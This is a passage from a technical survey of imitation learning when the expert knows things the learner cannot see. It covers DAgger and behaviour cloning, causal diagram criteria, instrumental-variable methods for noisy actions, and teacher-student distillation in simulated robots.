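When the clone was given the speed, adding history lowered its success rate by almost ten points, and the remedy only recovered that loss. Without the speed, adding history nearly tripled the success rate, and the remedy raised it by another eleven points. The effect of adding history evidently depends on whether it supplies something the learner needs.

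In the last row, DAgger did worse than the offline remedy in both columns, which counts against the view that interaction is the solution. Swamy and colleagues object that it is difficult to prove strong guarantees for offline remedies, or to argue that results in simulation will carry over to real problems. That objection is fair, but it doesn't explain why DAgger did worse. The most likely explanation is that this driving task contains little that the learner must discover by acting, so the theory's main reason for preferring DAgger hardly applies. Newer robot policies may not share the fault. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that they make too little use of past actions, and *BPP* (2026) has reopened the question of why history is hard to learn from.

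### Early errors and lasting errors

No learner can match the expert from the first step if it starts without knowing the hidden fact. Swamy and colleagues therefore require only that the difference between the expert's and the learner's average reward per step shrink to zero as the horizon H grows. The effect of a few bad steps at the start on this difference also shrinks to zero, provided the learner can recover from them.

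The learner can reach the target under two conditions. First, the history must eventually be informative enough that, for every function that scores actions using the context, some function that uses only the history gives arbitrarily close scores in long episodes. Second, the policy class Π must contain a policy whose mismatch with the expert shrinks to zero as the episode goes on. Swamy and colleagues call this second condition asymptotic realizability, and it is weaker than ordinary realizability, which requires a match from the first step.

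The analysis also uses the recoverability parameter μ from DAgger's bound, which is the largest loss that one mistake can cause. Here the maximum is taken over all states, all contexts and every scoring function that the analysis allows, because the true scoring function is unknown. In the bandit, μ is small because the expert would return to the correct arm on the next pull.

Let ε_on(t) be the mismatch between learner and expert at step t when the learner has been acting, and ε_off(t) the mismatch when the expert has been acting. Theorem 5.4 bounds the difference in average reward, in the limit of long episodes, by

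interactive: μ · ε_on(∞)

offline: Σ_t [ε_off(t) + δ(t)],

where ε_on(∞) is the mismatch that remains in the long run and δ(t) is the error at step t from scoring actions by the history instead of the context.

As in the earlier bounds, a mistake lowers the total reward by at most about μ after interactive training, but may lower it by an amount of order H after offline training. When the total loss is divided by H, the interactive bound depends only on the long-run rate of mistakes. The offline bound still depends on their sum, so an error at the first step counts just as much however large H is. Suppose the mismatch is one half at the first step and halves at each step after that. The interactive bound is then zero, while the offline bound is at least 1, which is uninformative if the reward at each step is between 0 and 1.

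A third bound covers methods that run the learner in the environment and compare its episodes with the expert's, without querying the expert. It also depends only on the long-run mismatch. In this theory, then, the learner needs practice in the environment, and querying an expert is only one way to use that practice. *Sequential Decision Making with Expert Demonstrations under Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2024) studies a related setting, in which the learner starts from demonstrations by experts who knew the context and then learns online while its own context stays fixed.

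Theorem 5.5 is meant to show that the offline bound cannot be improved in general. Its example is a walk along a cliff, where the learner steps off at step t with probability 1/(t + 1) and earns nothing after falling. The mismatch goes to zero, but the sum of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on grows without limit. The published proof adds up these losses as if the learner could fall more than once. The resulting average loss also grows without limit, which is impossible when rewards are bounded. The example still works after correcting this error. The chance of still being on the cliff after t steps is 1/(t + 1), so over 1,000 steps the learner collects less than 1 per cent of the expert's reward.

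The cliff is weak evidence for interaction, though. It has no hidden context, and nobody recovers from the fall, so μ is as large as the remaining length of the episode and the interactive bound is useless too. The bandit is better evidence, because the learner can correct its mistakes there and the clone still fails to. However, the proof that the bandit meets the theory's conditions assumes that chance sometimes replaces the learner's pull with another, so the learner keeps trying every arm. A good average over an endless drive is also little comfort if the car misses the stop sign in the first minute and crashes.

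### Two running robots

Swamy and colleagues also tested trained networks on two simulated robots. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to run at a target speed drawn at random between 0 and 3 for each episode. The expert saw the target, while the learner saw only whether its own speed was above or below the target. Ant, a four-legged robot, had a target between 0 and 1.5 that was revealed to the learner only after the first 200 steps. The learners trained on 25 demonstrations, using either the current state alone or the last five states and four actions. The expert's average reward was 560 on HalfCheetah and 300 on Ant.

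On both robots, cloning with memory earned less reward than cloning without it. DAgger showed no such sharp drop, and it eventually predicted the expert's actions better with memory than without. When Ant's target was revealed, every method's error fell, but the DAgger learners' error fell the most.

The results fit the theory, with some reservations. DAgger had the same computing budget as cloning but more data. On HalfCheetah, it got nine further rounds of 20 episodes each, labelled by the expert. A memory of five steps is far shorter than the full history that the theorems assume. On Ant, that memory can hardly help the learner infer a target that has not yet been revealed, so the damage there may come more from copying than from a wrong inference about the context.

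Wen and colleagues had earlier found the opposite on versions of the same two robots. When they hid the joint velocities, adding one earlier observation raised the clone's reward from −38 to 820 on HalfCheetah and from 1,300 to 1,750 on Ant. Timing probably explains the difference. The learner can work out a velocity immediately from two successive positions, so it has no initial period in which it is bound to make mistakes. It needs more time to work out a hidden target speed, and by then the history already contains its own bad guesses.

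### Can demonstrations alone be enough?

Swamy and colleagues call interaction with the environment "both necessary and sufficient" for preventing these errors. Ortega and colleagues explain why demonstrations alone are not enough. If a learner practising on a recorded episode picks a different first action from the expert's, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that starts with the learner's action does not help, because it may come from a different context. They conclude that the learner needs assumptions about the hidden variable.

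*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) assumes that the way the environment responds fully determines how the expert behaves, so a hidden variable fitted to explain the responses also explains the expert. The learner can fit both from the record and, once it is acting, update its beliefs from the responses alone. In the noisy bandit, one could sort long recorded episodes by the arm the expert favoured, then use the expert's slips to estimate how often a wrong arm gets the reply "wrong". This supplies every term of the interactive formula without any practice pulls. The expert's errors are again useful, because without them the record would contain no wrong pulls and the learner would have to guess the replies to them. Interaction is therefore necessary only where no such assumption is available.

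The most direct recent extension of the theory stays offline. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, let the hidden variable change during the episode and add noise that even the expert doesn't see. Without that noise, they bound the total loss by

H² (2ε/√d + 2δ),

where ε is the learner's training error, d is the number of dimensions of the action, and δ bounds how far the hidden variable may be from the best estimate that the history allows. This puts explicit quantities in place of the abstract sum in Theorem 5.4. It is also demanding. If each step is worth at most 1 and an episode has 1,000 steps, then δ must be below 0.0005 for the bound to improve on the trivial one, even with perfect training. A context that takes a while to identify will not meet that.

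The method also does not remove latching. In the noise-free case, its target is the expert's action given the history, averaged over the expert's own episodes. This is the same as the offline formula, so past actions still count as evidence. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis that restates the framework, describes such a policy as one that "accurately mimics the expert's behaviour". In the bandit, that description would be true only on the expert's own histories.

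Shao and colleagues also reran cloning with memory on HalfCheetah, Ant and a one-legged hopper, using 40 demonstrations of 500 steps and a hidden target speed that varied within each episode. Neither cloning with memory nor cloning without it learned a meaningful policy on any of the three. But they had added wind-like noise to both the states and the actions, and their tests on a simpler ticket-pricing task suggest that such noise is enough to make both versions fail. The failure is therefore consistent with the 2022 result but not a clean replication of it.

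## Hidden causes that history does not reveal

The learners in the bandit could work out the hidden fact because it stayed the same and kept affecting what they saw. Many hidden facts cannot be worked out this way. Suppose a doctor sees each patient once, and half the patients have a condition that the doctor notices on examination but never writes down. The doctor prescribes drug B to patients with the condition and drug A to the rest, and everyone recovers.

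This record fits two different worlds. In one, B cures everybody and A fails in patients with the condition. In the other, A cures everybody and B fails in patients without it. A learner that cannot examine patients could match the doctor's results in either world by always giving the drug that cures everybody, but the demonstrations don't show which drug that is. In both worlds half the patients get A, half get B and all of them recover, so more records would not help.

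If the learner gives B with probability p, it cures a fraction (1 + p)/2 of patients in the world where B always works, and 1 − p/2 in the world where A always works. The learner cannot cure everyone in both worlds, whatever the value of p. Behaviour cloning sets p to one half and cures three quarters of patients in either world.

### Seeing an action and setting it

A structural causal model describes such a situation with a function for each variable that determines its value from some of the other variables and from external random factors. Here chance determines the condition, the condition determines the drug, and the condition and the drug together determine recovery. The condition is a confounder because it influences both the action (the drug) and the outcome (recovery).

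One way to ask what happens when a patient gets B is to leave the model unchanged and look at the patients for whom the doctor chose B, all of whom recover. Another is to replace the function that chose the drug with the constant B, which is written do(B). Recovery is then certain if B is the drug that always works, but has a probability of only one half if A is the one that always works. Similarly, do(π) replaces the expert's choice with the learner's policy π and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

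Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call these two activities seeing and doing. (A third, imagining, covers questions such as whether the hard braking prevented an accident.) A clone learns from demonstrations, which are a record of seeing, but its success depends on what happens when it acts.

Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the learner can compute, from the record, a policy that produces the same distribution of rewards as the expert's in every model consistent with what the learner knows. The doctor's performance is not imitable, because two models produce the same record and no single policy matches the doctor's distribution of rewards in both.

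### A test on a diagram

The learner knows a causal diagram, which has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. It doesn't need to know the functions or probabilities behind the arrows. Zhang and colleagues' test, the π-backdoor criterion, applies to a set Z of variables that the learner can see before it acts. Z passes if it blocks every path between the action and the reward that remains after deleting the arrows that leave the action. The learner can then copy how often the expert takes each action given Z, and it will earn the expert's distribution of rewards. If no Z passes, no policy computed from the record can guarantee that distribution for every model that fits the diagram.

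A path may follow arrows in either direction. A variable in Z blocks any path through it, unless two arrows on the path point into that variable. In that case, the path is blocked unless Z contains the variable or something it influences.

Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a driving example in which the criterion can hold or fail. The driver reacts to a car horn, but the record contains only camera images. Whether the horn sounds depends on the cars ahead, behind and to the side, and the same cars determine which action is right. One path therefore runs from the action back to the horn, then back to the car at the side, and on to the reward. If the learner has cameras facing all three ways, it sees the cars, which block every such path, so the criterion holds even though the horn stays hidden.

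In the numerical version, each of the three positions is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the horn sounds when their sum is odd, and the driver should act exactly when it sounds. A learner with all three views can compute the sum and, like the driver, earns 1 every time. Without the side camera, the path through the side car is open and the criterion fails. The other two views carry no information about whether the sum is odd, so every policy earns 0.5 on average. The tail-light example fails for the same reason: the tail light influences both the braking and the reward, with no visible variable in between.

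The exception for head-to-head arrows means that a learner can do worse by using more of what it sees. Zhang and colleagues tested this on highway recordings that they altered to fit a diagram. The learner could see the speed of the car in front and whether the car on the left was braking. The driver on the left reacted to the tail light and the weather. The weather also affected the reward, but the expert did not react to it. When the learner used only the speed of the car in front, its distribution of rewards almost matched the expert's, with a distance of 0.0018, where 0 means identical. When it also used the car on the left, the distance rose to 0.2937, because copying the expert's apparent response to that car made the learner's actions depend on the weather.

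A failed test is not always final, because the numbers in a particular record may rule out some of the models that the diagram allows. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, an unseen variable influences the action and the outcome, but the action affects the outcome only through a visible intermediate step that the unseen variable does not affect directly. If the outcome is recorded too, the learner can estimate how the action changes the step and how the step changes the outcome, and combine the two. The expert succeeds 82 per cent of the time, as does a learner that always chooses one particular action of the two available. A clone that copied the expert's action frequencies would succeed 70 per cent of the time. The doctor's record has no intermediate step of this kind.

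### When a later action repairs an earlier one

When there are several decisions, Kumor and colleagues test the last action first and work backwards. Before testing each action, they redraw the diagram so that the learner's policy already controls all the later ones. An action passes if some visible set blocks the paths as before, or if, given the learner's later actions, it no longer affects the reward.

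Suppose a driver who knows the way picks a lane, passes a road sign, and then turns in the direction of that lane. Only the final turn matters. The learner doesn't know the way, so it picks the wrong lane half the time. In the record, the lane and the sign always agree, so either one predicts the turn perfectly. But when the learner has picked the wrong lane, turning according to the lane repeats the mistake, while following the sign corrects it. The diagram shows that the learner should use the sign, because the sign does not depend on the learner's guess. If the sign came after the turn, the criterion would fail.

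Kumor and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. On a diagram like this one, the learner's average reward differed from the expert's by 0.04 per cent when the learner used the variables selected by the criterion, and by 0.26 per cent when it used every variable it could observe. Ignoring the diagram therefore made little difference on average in randomly generated models, whereas the examples built on odd and even sums are worst cases.

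A learner that does not observe everything needs to know where the hidden variables do not act. Every arrow missing from the causal diagram is a claim that one variable does not directly affect another. In the horn example, somebody has to know that other drivers sound their horns only because of cars that the cameras can see. If they also do it to warn of a flat tyre, a new path runs through the tyre and the criterion fails. The recorded data may not be enough to check such a claim. For example, the drone footage would be enough for imitation if the tail light affected only the driver and not the reward, but the footage shows neither the tail light nor the reward.

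### Noise that the expert does not see

The condition, the horn and the tail light all influence the expert's decision. A different problem arises when something the expert doesn't see corrupts the recorded action. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a quadcopter pilot trying to fly straight in a persistent wind. The wind changes the craft's heading, so the recorded action is not the one the pilot intended. It also moves the craft, so the recorded position and the recorded action share a cause. The learner has all the information the pilot used, but it lacks an accurate record of what the pilot meant to do.

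Economists handle similar problems with instrumental variables. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* illustrates the method with airline ticket sales. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so a naive learner may conclude that high prices attract customers. Fuel costs change ticket prices without changing how many people want to fly, so comparing sales at times of high and low fuel costs isolates the effect of the price. An instrument such as the fuel cost must be independent of the hidden cause, affect the input (the price), and affect the output (sales) only through that input.

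For the quadcopter, its position before the latest gust can serve as the instrument. Suppose the pilot aims to steer back by half the distance from the intended path, so the intended action at position s is −0.5s. Before the gust, the craft is at z, either 1 metre to the right of the path (z = 1) or 1 metre to the left (z = −1). The gust u is also 1 or −1, and it shifts both the position and the steering, so s = z + u and the recorded action is a = −0.5s + u. The four combinations of z and u are equally likely.

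| Earlier position z | Gust u | Position s | Intended action | Recorded action a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

At each of the three positions s, the recorded action averages zero, so cloning the average action produces a policy that never steers, however many flights are recorded. Grouping the rows by earlier position, z, recovers the pilot's rule, because the gusts cancel within each group. When z is 1, the average position is 1 and the average action is −0.5. When z is −1, the averages are −1 and 0.5. The slope is therefore −0.5. For linear rules, Swamy and colleagues give the formula β = E[za]/E[zs], which here is −0.5/1.

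The general form of this calculation is a conditional moment restriction:

E[a − π(s) | z] = 0.

For every value of the instrument, the policy's average action must equal the average recorded action. This condition gives two equations in the example, but a policy that can choose a separate action at each of the three positions has three unknowns, so the policy class matters here too. Steering by −2 at position 2, by 1 at position 0 and by 0 at position −2 also satisfies both equations. Only the assumption that the pilot's rule is a straight line excludes this policy.

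The method also assumes that the noise is added to the action, which lets it recover the pilot's rule in cases where the graphical criterion fails.

### Private knowledge and noise together

A record can contain both problems. In the full framework of Shao and colleagues, the recorded action is the expert's choice plus noise that the expert doesn't see. In their main example, an airline's pricing expert knows about seasons and events that are missing from the data, and fluctuating operating costs then shift the final price. (Costs are a nuisance here because the learner is copying the pricing and not estimating the effect of price on sales.)

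Besides additive noise, the framework assumes that the noise at one step is independent of the noise k steps earlier. The history up to k steps ago, h_{t−k}, can then serve as the instrument, and the learner looks for a policy that satisfies

E[a_t − π(h_t) | h_{t−k}] = 0.

Their algorithm, DML-IL, first fits a model that continues a history k steps into the future. It then trains the policy on these generated histories instead of the recorded ones, which share their noise with the recorded action. The loss of reward is at most

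H² (cεν + 2δ),

where ε is the error in satisfying the restriction, c describes how strongly a small change in the action shows through the noise, and δ, as in the noise-free bound, covers what the history leaves unknown. The remaining factor, ν, measures how much a weak instrument magnifies errors. It grows with k, because older history predicts the present less well.

DML-IL earned the highest reward on ticket pricing and the three simulated robots, where cloning had failed. It outperformed ResiduIL, Swamy and colleagues' method, which corrects for noise but does not infer what the expert knew. When the noise in the pricing task lasted 20 steps, however, DML-IL did little better than ResiduIL, because a history that ended 20 steps ago contained almost no information about the current season.

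The user has to supply k, and Shao and colleagues tested the effect of setting it too low in tasks where the true value was 10. A score of 1 is the expert's reward without noise, and 0 is the reward of a random policy.

| k given to the algorithm | HalfCheetah | Ticket pricing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (correct) | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
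| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

If k is set too high, the instrument remains valid but becomes weaker. Setting k slightly too low does mild damage, but lowering it further ruins the policy. On HalfCheetah, the score halves when k drops from 6 to 5. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that k generally cannot be verified from data, and they recommend relying on knowledge of the task. They also warn that the method does not suit much of healthcare, where the noise is often not additive.

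### Faulty measurements

Sometimes the record includes a noisy measurement of the hidden variable. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (Bo and Ghassami, 2026) considers clinicians who act on a patient's current vital signs and on how severe the illness was a little earlier. The learner sees the vital signs but only a noisy measurement of the severity. Within one hospital, using that measurement usually helps the learner imitate the clinicians. In another hospital, with differently calibrated equipment, the same reading may correspond to a different severity. Ignoring the measurement does not solve the problem, because the relation between vital signs and severity may also differ there.

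Bo and Ghassami therefore aim for a different policy. For given vital signs, it takes the action the expert would choose most often if the vital signs were set to those values and the severity were drawn at random from the whole population. If the expert's rule stays the same, this policy can differ between two hospitals only when severe illness is more common in one of them.

Their method, CausIL, infers this policy from two imperfect indicators of severity, the noisy measurement and the previous vital signs. For each action, it looks for a function of the measurement and the current vital signs whose average, given the current and previous vital signs, equals the probability that the expert takes the action. It then averages this function over all measurements in the record, holding the current vital signs fixed, to get the new policy's probability of taking that action.

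The calculation is valid only if severity accounts for any link between the measurement and the vital signs, and if the previous vital signs do not separately influence the action. Both indicators must also carry enough information to tell the levels of severity apart, so with three levels, each needs at least three distinct values.

The researchers tested CausIL on hourly intensive-care records, with five vital signs as the visible state and blood lactate as the hidden severity. The data contained no treatments, so they simulated an expert who chose among three levels of support. When they changed the measurement error between training and testing, the error of the clone that used the measurement rose sharply. CausIL's error was lower and stayed stable, both in that test and when the test patients had longer stays and higher lactate.

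This robustness has a drawback, which comes from the choice of target. Suppose that 10 per cent of all patients are severely ill, that 80 per cent of patients with very low blood pressure are, and that the doctor steps up treatment exactly when the illness is severe. For a patient with very low blood pressure, CausIL's target still uses the 10 per cent figure, so it does not step up treatment. The doctor would step up treatment in 80 per cent of such cases, and a clone that picks the doctor's most frequent action would do so in all of them.

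### Longer tasks

The sequential criterion becomes impractical in long tasks because the diagram has separate variables for every step and the sets of variables to use keep growing. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, shorten the calculation with two assumptions. The first is that nothing more than k steps old directly influences the present or shares a hidden cause with it. The second is that the same causal structure repeats at every step. They can then apply the criterion to a diagram of k + 1 steps and reuse the answer throughout the episode. The first assumption excludes a hidden context that lasts the whole episode, such as the correct arm of the bandit, because such a context links every step to every other.

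The experiments used simulated robots that had to find their way through mazes. In the ant tasks, the expert saw which way the robot was facing. The learner instead had a compass disturbed by the same wind that pushed the robot. The humanoid tasks used ground tremors and a vibration sensor in a similar way. The causal learners dropped the misleading sensor. Two of them, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, also practised in the environment and learned from the results. The figures are percentages of successful trials.

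| Maze | Expert | Cloning, all sensors | Cloning, sensor dropped | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6 | 0.0 | 77.9 | 90.7 | 84.3 |
| Ant, large | 55.9 | 0.0 | 39.8 | 45.0 | 58.9 |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 24.7 | 19.1 |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 |

In the medium ant maze, removing one sensor raised cloning's success rate from zero to 78 per cent. In the two middle rows, practice raised it considerably further. The last row shows little because even the expert nearly always failed.

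These results are limited to tests in which the researchers changed the distribution of the wind and the tremors after training. Before the change, the practising learners that used every sensor earned about as much as those that dropped one, and sometimes more. The experiment shows that a misleading sensor is dangerous when conditions change, and that testing under the original conditions does not reveal this. Tagor and colleagues also note that hiding the robot's orientation violates the full condition for imitation, so the policies only approximate the expert's and the theory does not guarantee their success.

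### Who can draw the diagram?

Tagor and colleagues knew the diagram because they had built the environment. Few people who collect demonstrations have that knowledge. Someone who records a thousand surgeons cannot list everything the surgeons noticed, let alone say which of those things had no effect on the patients.

Kumor and colleagues reply that a learner facing hidden variables has to get this knowledge from somewhere, and they call the diagram a "fundamental requirement". The example of the doctor's two drugs supports their view, since no analysis of that record could reveal which drug always works. Ordinary cloning is also subject to this requirement, because anyone who clones without drawing a diagram is assuming full observability, which is itself a claim about which arrows are missing from the diagram.

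Tagor and colleagues also say that methods based on instruments need no diagram but require stronger assumptions about the noise. Engineers can therefore choose what to assume, but they still have no way to check it, as the trouble with k shows. Tagor and colleagues argue that their own two assumptions hold naturally in physics-based control tasks, where forces act locally and the laws are the same at every step. This defence is reasonable for a robot with a known list of sensors, but it does not help with the surgeons, because nobody has listed their reasons.

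## Teachers that see more than the learner will

Surgeons cannot list everything behind their decisions, but a simulator stores the complete state of its world, so anyone who trains a robot in one knows exactly what information the expert used. The expert is usually another program, which roboticists call the teacher. They use the term "distillation" for training a learner with fewer inputs to match the teacher.

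The teacher trains first, using reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) on the full state. The learner then trains to match the teacher's actions from camera images or other sensor readings, either by cloning or with DAgger. Trial and error takes much less computation on a short list of positions and speeds than on images, and because the teacher is a program, it can supply as many action labels as DAgger needs.

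Distillation sometimes loses little performance. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, a robot arm pushes objects aside to reach a target and often blocks its own camera's view. The teacher, which knows where every object is, succeeded in 96.7 per cent of 511 simulated scenes, and the learner in 90.7 per cent. With equal budgets of 26,373 labels, a learner trained partly on states it had reached itself succeeded in 87.8 per cent of scenes, and one trained only by cloning the teacher in 66.7 per cent. But little stays hidden from this learner. It starts with a clear view of the scene and a simulated run of the teacher's plan, so it only has to keep track of what has moved since.

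### An average of the teacher's actions

Often several states look the same to the learner. Let o be everything it sees, including any history, and let P(s | o) be how often state s lies behind o in the training data. If π_T is the teacher's policy, the learner's average logarithmic loss at o is

−Σ_s P(s | o) Σ_a π_T(a | s) log π(a | o).

The learner's policy π(a | o) cannot vary with s, so the loss depends on the teacher only through its average over the states. It is smallest when the learner reproduces that average:

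π(a | o) = Σ_s P(s | o) π_T(a | s).

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved this result in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* and call it policy averaging. If the learner minimises squared error instead, as is common with continuous actions, it averages the actions themselves. For example, if the teacher swerves left in one state and right in another to avoid an obstacle that the learner cannot locate, the learner drives straight ahead.

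As in the bandit, DAgger with a full history learns the correct weights P(s | o), unlike cloning, but with either method the learner still averages the teacher's actions over the possible states.

### A teacher that never needs to look

Averaging is especially harmful when the learner should gather information before acting. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses a classic problem with two doors. One door, chosen at random, is worth 1 point and the other nothing. Listening costs 0.1 points and reveals the correct door. The teacher already knows which door is correct, so it opens that door at once and earns 1. The learner should listen first and earn 0.9, but distillation trains it to open a door at random, which earns 0.5 on average. The information gap is 0.1 and the learning gap is 0.4.

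DAgger does not close that learning gap. The teacher never listens in any state, so its average probability of listening is zero, whoever collects the data.

Averaging can do harm even when the learner has no way to gather information. In a variant without listening, opening the correct door earns 2 if it is the left door and 1 if it is the right door. The distilled learner still chooses at random, because the teacher's actions show which door is correct but not how much it is worth. It earns 0.75 on average, while always opening the left door would earn an average of 1.

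Weihs and colleagues describe a harsher case with four doors. One door gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code, which is the same in every episode. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2. Its imitator opens one of those three doors at random and gets −0.67 on average, although it could have learned the code and received 1.

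In these games the learner cannot see the important fact at all, but partial information does not remove the problem. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, measure how informative observations are by a number γ between 0 and 1. If two distributions over states differ by some amount, the distributions over observations they produce must differ by at least γ times that amount. For every γ below 1, they construct a one-step problem with two states in which the distilled policy earns nearly (1 − γ)/4 less than the best policy available to the learner, even with unlimited data and whichever policy collects it.

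### Learning to search from a teacher that never searches

A learner can still learn some kinds of search. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three doors, where the same door stays correct over several attempts. The learner makes some attempts, and then the teacher solves the same task from the start. The learner trains to predict the teacher's whole attempt, given the learner's earlier attempts. If the learner has failed at door A, the teacher goes to B in half of such cases and to C in the other half. If it has failed at both A and B, the teacher always goes to C.

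So the learner chooses at random among the doors that are still possible. It needs two attempts on average, compared with three for independent guesses. Statisticians call this strategy posterior sampling. The learner draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by how probable each one is given the evidence, then acts as if it were true.

A learner trained on DAgger's step-by-step labels may take one step towards B and the next towards C. Training on whole attempts prevents this. Once the learner has set off towards B, it carries on, because a teacher heading that way would. Latching rests on the same inference, but here the inference lasts only until the attempt ends. A failed attempt then becomes part of the learner's history, and the next labels account for it correctly.

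If the learner's average error on its own histories is ε, its total loss over K attempts exceeds that of exact posterior sampling by order εK. For a learner trained on a fixed set of histories, the excess can grow as εK². Across eleven environments, the method achieved about twice the reward of competing methods for the same amount of exploration, and it needed up to a hundred times less practice than reinforcement learning. It also outperformed cloning in a test of only ten trials on a real robot arm, which had to find and lift a cube with its cameras off.

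Poddar and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote its own control programs, on a task where a robot must find a peg with a wrist camera and insert it in a hole. Claude succeeded about 50 per cent of the time and their learner about 78 per cent. They conclude that frontier models lack the ability to explore. The evidence for this is thin, because Claude trailed the teacher by almost as much when both had full information, with 65 per cent success against about 90.

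The search works because the teacher's own actions are informative when they fail. For example, opening a wrong door rules it out. The learner still cannot learn to listen, because no teacher ever does it, and Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

### When distillation provably works

Averaging is harmless if only one state is possible. Cai and colleagues' deterministic filter condition guarantees this. The first observation must determine the first state, and after that the previous state, the last action and the new observation must together determine the current state. A robot in a known maze meets the condition if it always starts in the same place and its moves never fail. The learner can work out the state step by step and then apply the teacher's policy.

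If the reconstruction contains an error in at most a fraction ε of episodes, and the reward at each step is at most 1, the learner loses at most Hε reward on average, where H is the horizon. The number of episodes needed to learn the reconstruction is polynomial in the horizon and in the numbers of states, actions and observations. Without access to the state during training, learning can take far more episodes. Song and colleagues cite a lower bound of order A^L episodes when there are A actions and the learner needs its last L observations to identify the state. With four actions and ten observations, A^L is about a million.

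*Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes Rapid Motor Adaptation, a practical method related to this idea. The teacher knows the physical settings that the simulator randomizes, and the learner infers them from its recent observations.

Robots rarely meet the condition exactly. Song and colleagues trained networks to predict the state in three simulated walking and running tasks, and the networks still made errors, especially in the early steps. They therefore study the decodability error, the probability that the best guess at the state is wrong. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, a learner that averages with the correct weights loses at most twice the sum of this error over all steps.

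The size of the sum depends on how random the dynamics are. In their model, each observation identifies the state, except that with a small probability δ the observation can be anything. If the state changes deterministically, evidence accumulates and the error shrinks exponentially from step to step, so the sum stays of order δ however long the episode is. But if the state is redrawn at random at every step, old observations are useless and the error never shrinks. The learner's episodes can then differ from the teacher's by an amount of order δH, however much the learner remembers. With δ at 1 per cent, a hundred steps are enough to make the two very different.

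Reinforcement learning on observations handles this second case well. It has no teacher to match, so it only has to find the best action for what the learner can see. To work with a short memory, it needs recent observations to be about as informative as the whole history. The latest observation alone meets this requirement when the state is redrawn at random at every step.

Song and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with image-based control. Without motor noise, DAgger performed best on all three tasks and converged faster than reinforcement learning, even counting the time to train the teacher. When they added motor noise, reinforcement learning outperformed DAgger at the higher noise levels. Longer memory sometimes helped reinforcement learning but not DAgger.

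They also varied the horizon from 50 to 450 steps. The clone's shortfall grew strongly with the horizon, whereas Foster and colleagues had found little growth in similar tasks when the learner saw the full state. This suggests that the compounding errors predicted by the older theory reappear when realizability fails.

### Teachers that the learner can follow

The teacher that performs a task best may not be the best one to copy. Song and colleagues distilled several teachers into learners that had to cope with a motor noise of 0.2. Some teachers trained with more noise produced better learners than the teacher trained at 0.2. The improvement was large for a simulated humanoid and small for a dog. One likely reason is that a teacher used to noise acts similarly in similar states, so the learner has less need to tell those states apart.

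*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (Messikommer, Xing and colleagues, 2024) trains the teacher and learner together, reducing the teacher's reward wherever its action probabilities differ from the learner's. In one maze, only the teacher can tell lava from safe ground. The learner fails to copy an ordinary teacher, which walks through the maze, but succeeds in copying the penalised teacher, which walks around it.

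They also tested a quadrotor that must avoid pillars. The teacher knows the distance to each pillar, while the learner has a camera with a narrow view. With the penalty, the teacher pointed the camera in the direction of flight, although it did not need the camera to fly. The table gives the learners' success rates on this task and on one where a robot arm opens a drawer.

| Training method | Quadrotor | Drawer |
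|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| DAgger | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Shared output layers, no penalty | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Shared output layers and penalty | 0.46 | 0.88 |

The ordinary methods failed on the quadrotor even though every teacher succeeded more than 98 per cent of the time. But most of the improvement there came from letting the teacher and learner share the last layers of their networks. The penalty and the related training step added only eight points, compared with 27 on the drawer task.

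To address the problem in the two-door games, Li and colleagues keep the teacher even closer to the learner. In each cycle of their method, Guided Policy Optimization, the teacher collects data and improves slightly by reinforcement learning, the learner copies the teacher, and the teacher restarts from the learner's policy.

The small steps preserve information about how much each door is worth. In the game with unequal doors, suppose the teacher and the learner both start by opening each door with probability 0.5. When the left door is correct and worth 2, one update raises the teacher's probability of opening it to 0.60. When the right door is correct and worth 1, the update lowers that probability by half as much, to 0.45. The learner copies the average, 0.525, and the teacher restarts from there. After many rounds, both always open the left door. A fully trained teacher would open the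 left door with probability 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so a learner that copied the average would stay at 0.5.

Li and colleagues prove that, with exact updates, the learner improves just as it would if trained directly with reinforcement learning. In their experiments, the method solved both door games, including the one that requires listening, through imitation alone. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning on a hard memory game. They attribute this to the learner not remembering enough to follow the teacher, and to a limit so loose that the teacher could act in ways the learner could not imitate.

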